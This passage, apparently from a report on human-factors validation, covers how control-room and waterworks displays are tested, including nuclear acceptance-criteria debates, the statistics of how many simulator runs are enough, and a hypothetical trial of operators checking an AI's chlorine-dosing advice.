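4. Participants train until their performance stops changing, but not on the test scenarios.
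5. A pilot study with other participants checks the method.
6. Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios, in varied order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because chance evens out differences only when there are many crews.
7. Analysts leave a margin of error, because real performance may vary more than performance in the test.

Each measure either decides whether the design is acceptable (pass/fail) or helps explain what happened (diagnostic). Each also needs a criterion, which the NRC allows to be based on an engineering requirement, an existing system known to be acceptable, a norm from many earlier systems, or expert judgement. At the waterworks, "outlet closed within 120 minutes of the fault" is a requirement, while "at least as fast as with the old display" is a comparison with an existing system. A new display could pass that comparison and still be unsafe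 if the old one was poor. Before the design is accepted, the company must correct any problem that a pass/fail measure reveals.

The test comes late, when changes are expensive. Pedro Trueba Alonso of the engineering firm Tecnatom, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), warns that important findings at the very end can be very difficult to act on. He recommends partial validations earlier in the design. The agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) develops this idea into a series of coordinated validations. Trueba Alonso also associates freezing the simulator with research and says that licensing scenarios should run without interruptions, which limits the use of SAGAT in licensing.

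### The dispute over acceptance criteria

In February 2015, 28 invited experts met in Charlotte, North Carolina, to discuss when a validation gives reasonable confidence in a control room. They disagreed about what a pass means. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, one participant, Fuld, argued that a validation can prove a design is not yet adequate, if a crew breaks a safety limit, but can never prove that it is adequate. He wanted a few objective pass/fail criteria based on safety limits, and thought that confidence should come from careful development instead of repeated successes.

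A simple calculation supports his caution about passes. If crews using a dangerous design miss a particular fault 20% of the time, and five crews each face it once, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five will catch it and the design will pass.

Gyrd Skraaning proposed replacing predetermined criteria with a separate stage of judgement. Analysts would first look for patterns in the results and then decide whether the whole system is acceptable. This allows for unanticipated problems, but it also makes it easier for a company that has already paid for the control room to explain away a bad result. Some participants thought a single failure with no pattern behind it was an aberration, while another view was that any crew that fails to achieve its mission has failed the validation.

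For the waterworks, the safest compromise is to fix a few safety criteria in advance and reject any display that fails one. Analysts could still use their judgement to reject a display that meets them all.

### How many runs are enough

The participants also disagreed about whether ordinary statistical tests make sense with so few crews. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that companies have guidance to use several crews but little guidance on how many.

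A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 runs without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 14%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a company needs 59 runs without a miss (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), or 93 runs in total if one operator misses the fault. The 59-run test will also fail many good displays, since a display with a true miss rate of 1% has only about a 55% chance of passing.

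These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs by one crew are not independent. A crew that understands the chlorine bars will probably catch the fault every time, and after the first fault it will be looking for the next. Suppose six crews each complete ten runs without a miss. If the runs were independent, the upper limit would be just under 5%. If each crew either always catches the fault or always misses it, the 60 runs count as only six independent ones, and the limit is 39%. The correct limit is probably between the two. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs by the same crew, the 60 runs are equivalent to roughly 60 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 16 independent ones, which gives a limit of about 17%.

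Companies could combine results from several stages. Thirty clean runs by other operators on a late prototype, added to 20 on the final display, would lower the limit from 14% to about 6%. This is valid only if the two versions are equally good, and designers usually change a prototype to fix its shortcomings. Some participants in Charlotte suggested Bayesian statistics, which can give earlier evidence partial weight, but somebody still has to decide how much.

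### Whether novices can stand in for operators

Students are much easier to recruit than licensed operators. *Novices as models of expert operators* summarises three experiments from an NRC programme with the University of Central Florida. Students worked on simplified versions of nuclear control-room tasks, an approach the researchers call "equal but different". The simplified tasks placed comparable mental demands on students and experts, so the researchers conclude that students can help identify workload-related safety concerns.

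That conclusion does not hold for every use of a display. A task simple enough for students leaves out much of the plant knowledge that an operator needs to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Students also lack the habits that operators form over years of quiet nights and false alarms. Reminders of accountability affected students but not professional pilots.

Watkins and colleagues describe how the programme later tested former licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. A former operator on the research team played the senior operator so that every participant had a similar experience. This makes individual tasks easier to compare but reveals less about how a real crew would decide together.

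A waterworks could therefore use students to test whether people can read the chlorine bars and how tiring the screen is to use. The final trial must use working operators, because its purpose is to test whether they check a program that has usually been right.

### A trial of two waterworks displays

Suppose several water companies together recruit 60 operators and randomly assign 30 to each of two displays. The old display shows the commanded dose and alarm tags. The new one has the chlorine bars, alarms that state the consequence, and raw readings beside the AI's advice. Both use the same sensors, and users of the old display can open the measured dose with two clicks, because otherwise the trial would show only that an extra sensor helps. Everyone trains until their performance stops improving, so that familiarity does not favour the old display.

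Each operator works four four-hour sessions alone, on different days, with telephone calls and deliveries to handle. The first session is uneventful, and all the AI's advice in it is right. Each of the others contains one problem:

| Problem | What happens | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pump fault | The pump reports 1 kilogram an hour but delivers 0.1, and the alarm does not sound | Test the water and close the outlet within 120 minutes |
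| Wrong AI advice | The cloudiness sensor sticks, and the program proposes a lower dose during heavy rain | Refuse the proposal |
| False sign of a fault | The scale under the drum fails while the pump works | Test the water and leave the outlet open |

The third problem is necessary because a display that frightened operators into closing the outlet every time would do well on the first problem. People check more after they have seen a failure, so five operators with each display get each of the six possible problem orders. The sessions take 960 hours, or 120 eight-hour days on one simulator.

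The safe responses are the main outcomes. Cross-check rates, workload, operators' answers about who is affected, and overrides of correct advice help explain them. Frozen-screen questions come in a short extra run at the end, so they can't give operators clues during the earlier runs. People outside the design team score the results from the simulator's records.

Before the trial, the companies agree to reject the new display if any of the following is true:

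- Its users do not close the outlet in time significantly more often after the pump fault. If 12 of 30 succeed with the old display, at least 21 of 30 must succeed with the new one.
- At least four fewer of its users refuse the wrong advice.
- At least four more of its users close the outlet needlessly.

If the true success rates for the pump fault are 40% and 80%, a trial of this size has about an 85% chance of finding a significant difference.

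The limits of four operators do not require statistical significance, because with 30 people in each group a real increase in harm could easily fail to reach it. If half of the users of each display refuse wrong advice, chance alone will produce a gap of four or more against the new display about 18% of the time. If the new display lowers the rate from 50% to 30%, a gap of that size will appear about three times in four. The companies accept that they will sometimes reject a new display unnecessarily so that they can detect most declines this large.

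The results might look like this:

| Outcome | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the outlet in time | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Refused the wrong advice | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Closed the outlet needlessly | 3 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The new display doubles the number of operators who deal with the pump fault in time, but the companies must reject it because five fewer operators refuse the AI's wrong advice. Perhaps the AI's proposal is more convincing when the readings are neatly presented. The designers could keep the bars, redesign the advice panel and run another trial with new operators. Even without that problem, six of 30 operators would have let poorly disinfected water reach the town, so the works would still need a reliable alarm or an automatic closure.

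### Following the display in service

A simulator cannot reproduce years of quiet shifts, and a company cannot wait for enough real faults to measure how well a display works. If a pump fails at night once in ten years, one waterworks would need 590 years to observe 59 failures, and 50 waterworks together would need about 12 years.

Planted errors and drills provide evidence sooner. The company can also track how long operators take to start a hand test after an alarm, and look for notes stuck to the screens, which often mean the screens are missing something. Someone other than the night operator should review these results, since gradual changes over weeks are hard to see from a single shift. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish overseers who correct single outputs in real time from those who look for problems across the whole system.

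Nuclear plants already collect data from drills, start-up tests and licensing examinations. Participants at the Charlotte workshop knew of no one who had compared such data with validation results. This comparison would show whether a display that passed on the simulator also works in the plant.

### Testing compliance with oversight rules

Companies covered by the EU AI Act will also have to show that people can oversee their systems effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare two ways to test this. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about over-reliance, has been adequately trained and has a stop button. Or researchers can observe whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly.

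The rejected waterworks display could satisfy such a checklist, even though 20 of the 30 operators who used it followed wrong advice. Experiments can reveal this kind of failure, but they need time and specialist skills, and their results may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often companies should repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper offers no data on how well this combination works.

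A harm table could help decide where an experiment is worth the cost. Advice that could send unsafe water to 80,000 people justifies an experiment, while a program that schedules deliveries may need only a checklist. Small companies could share an experiment if their displays and working conditions are similar enough.

Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify it afterwards as the best possible. A rejection rule written before the trial makes such a justification harder, because an auditor can compare the dated rule with the results.
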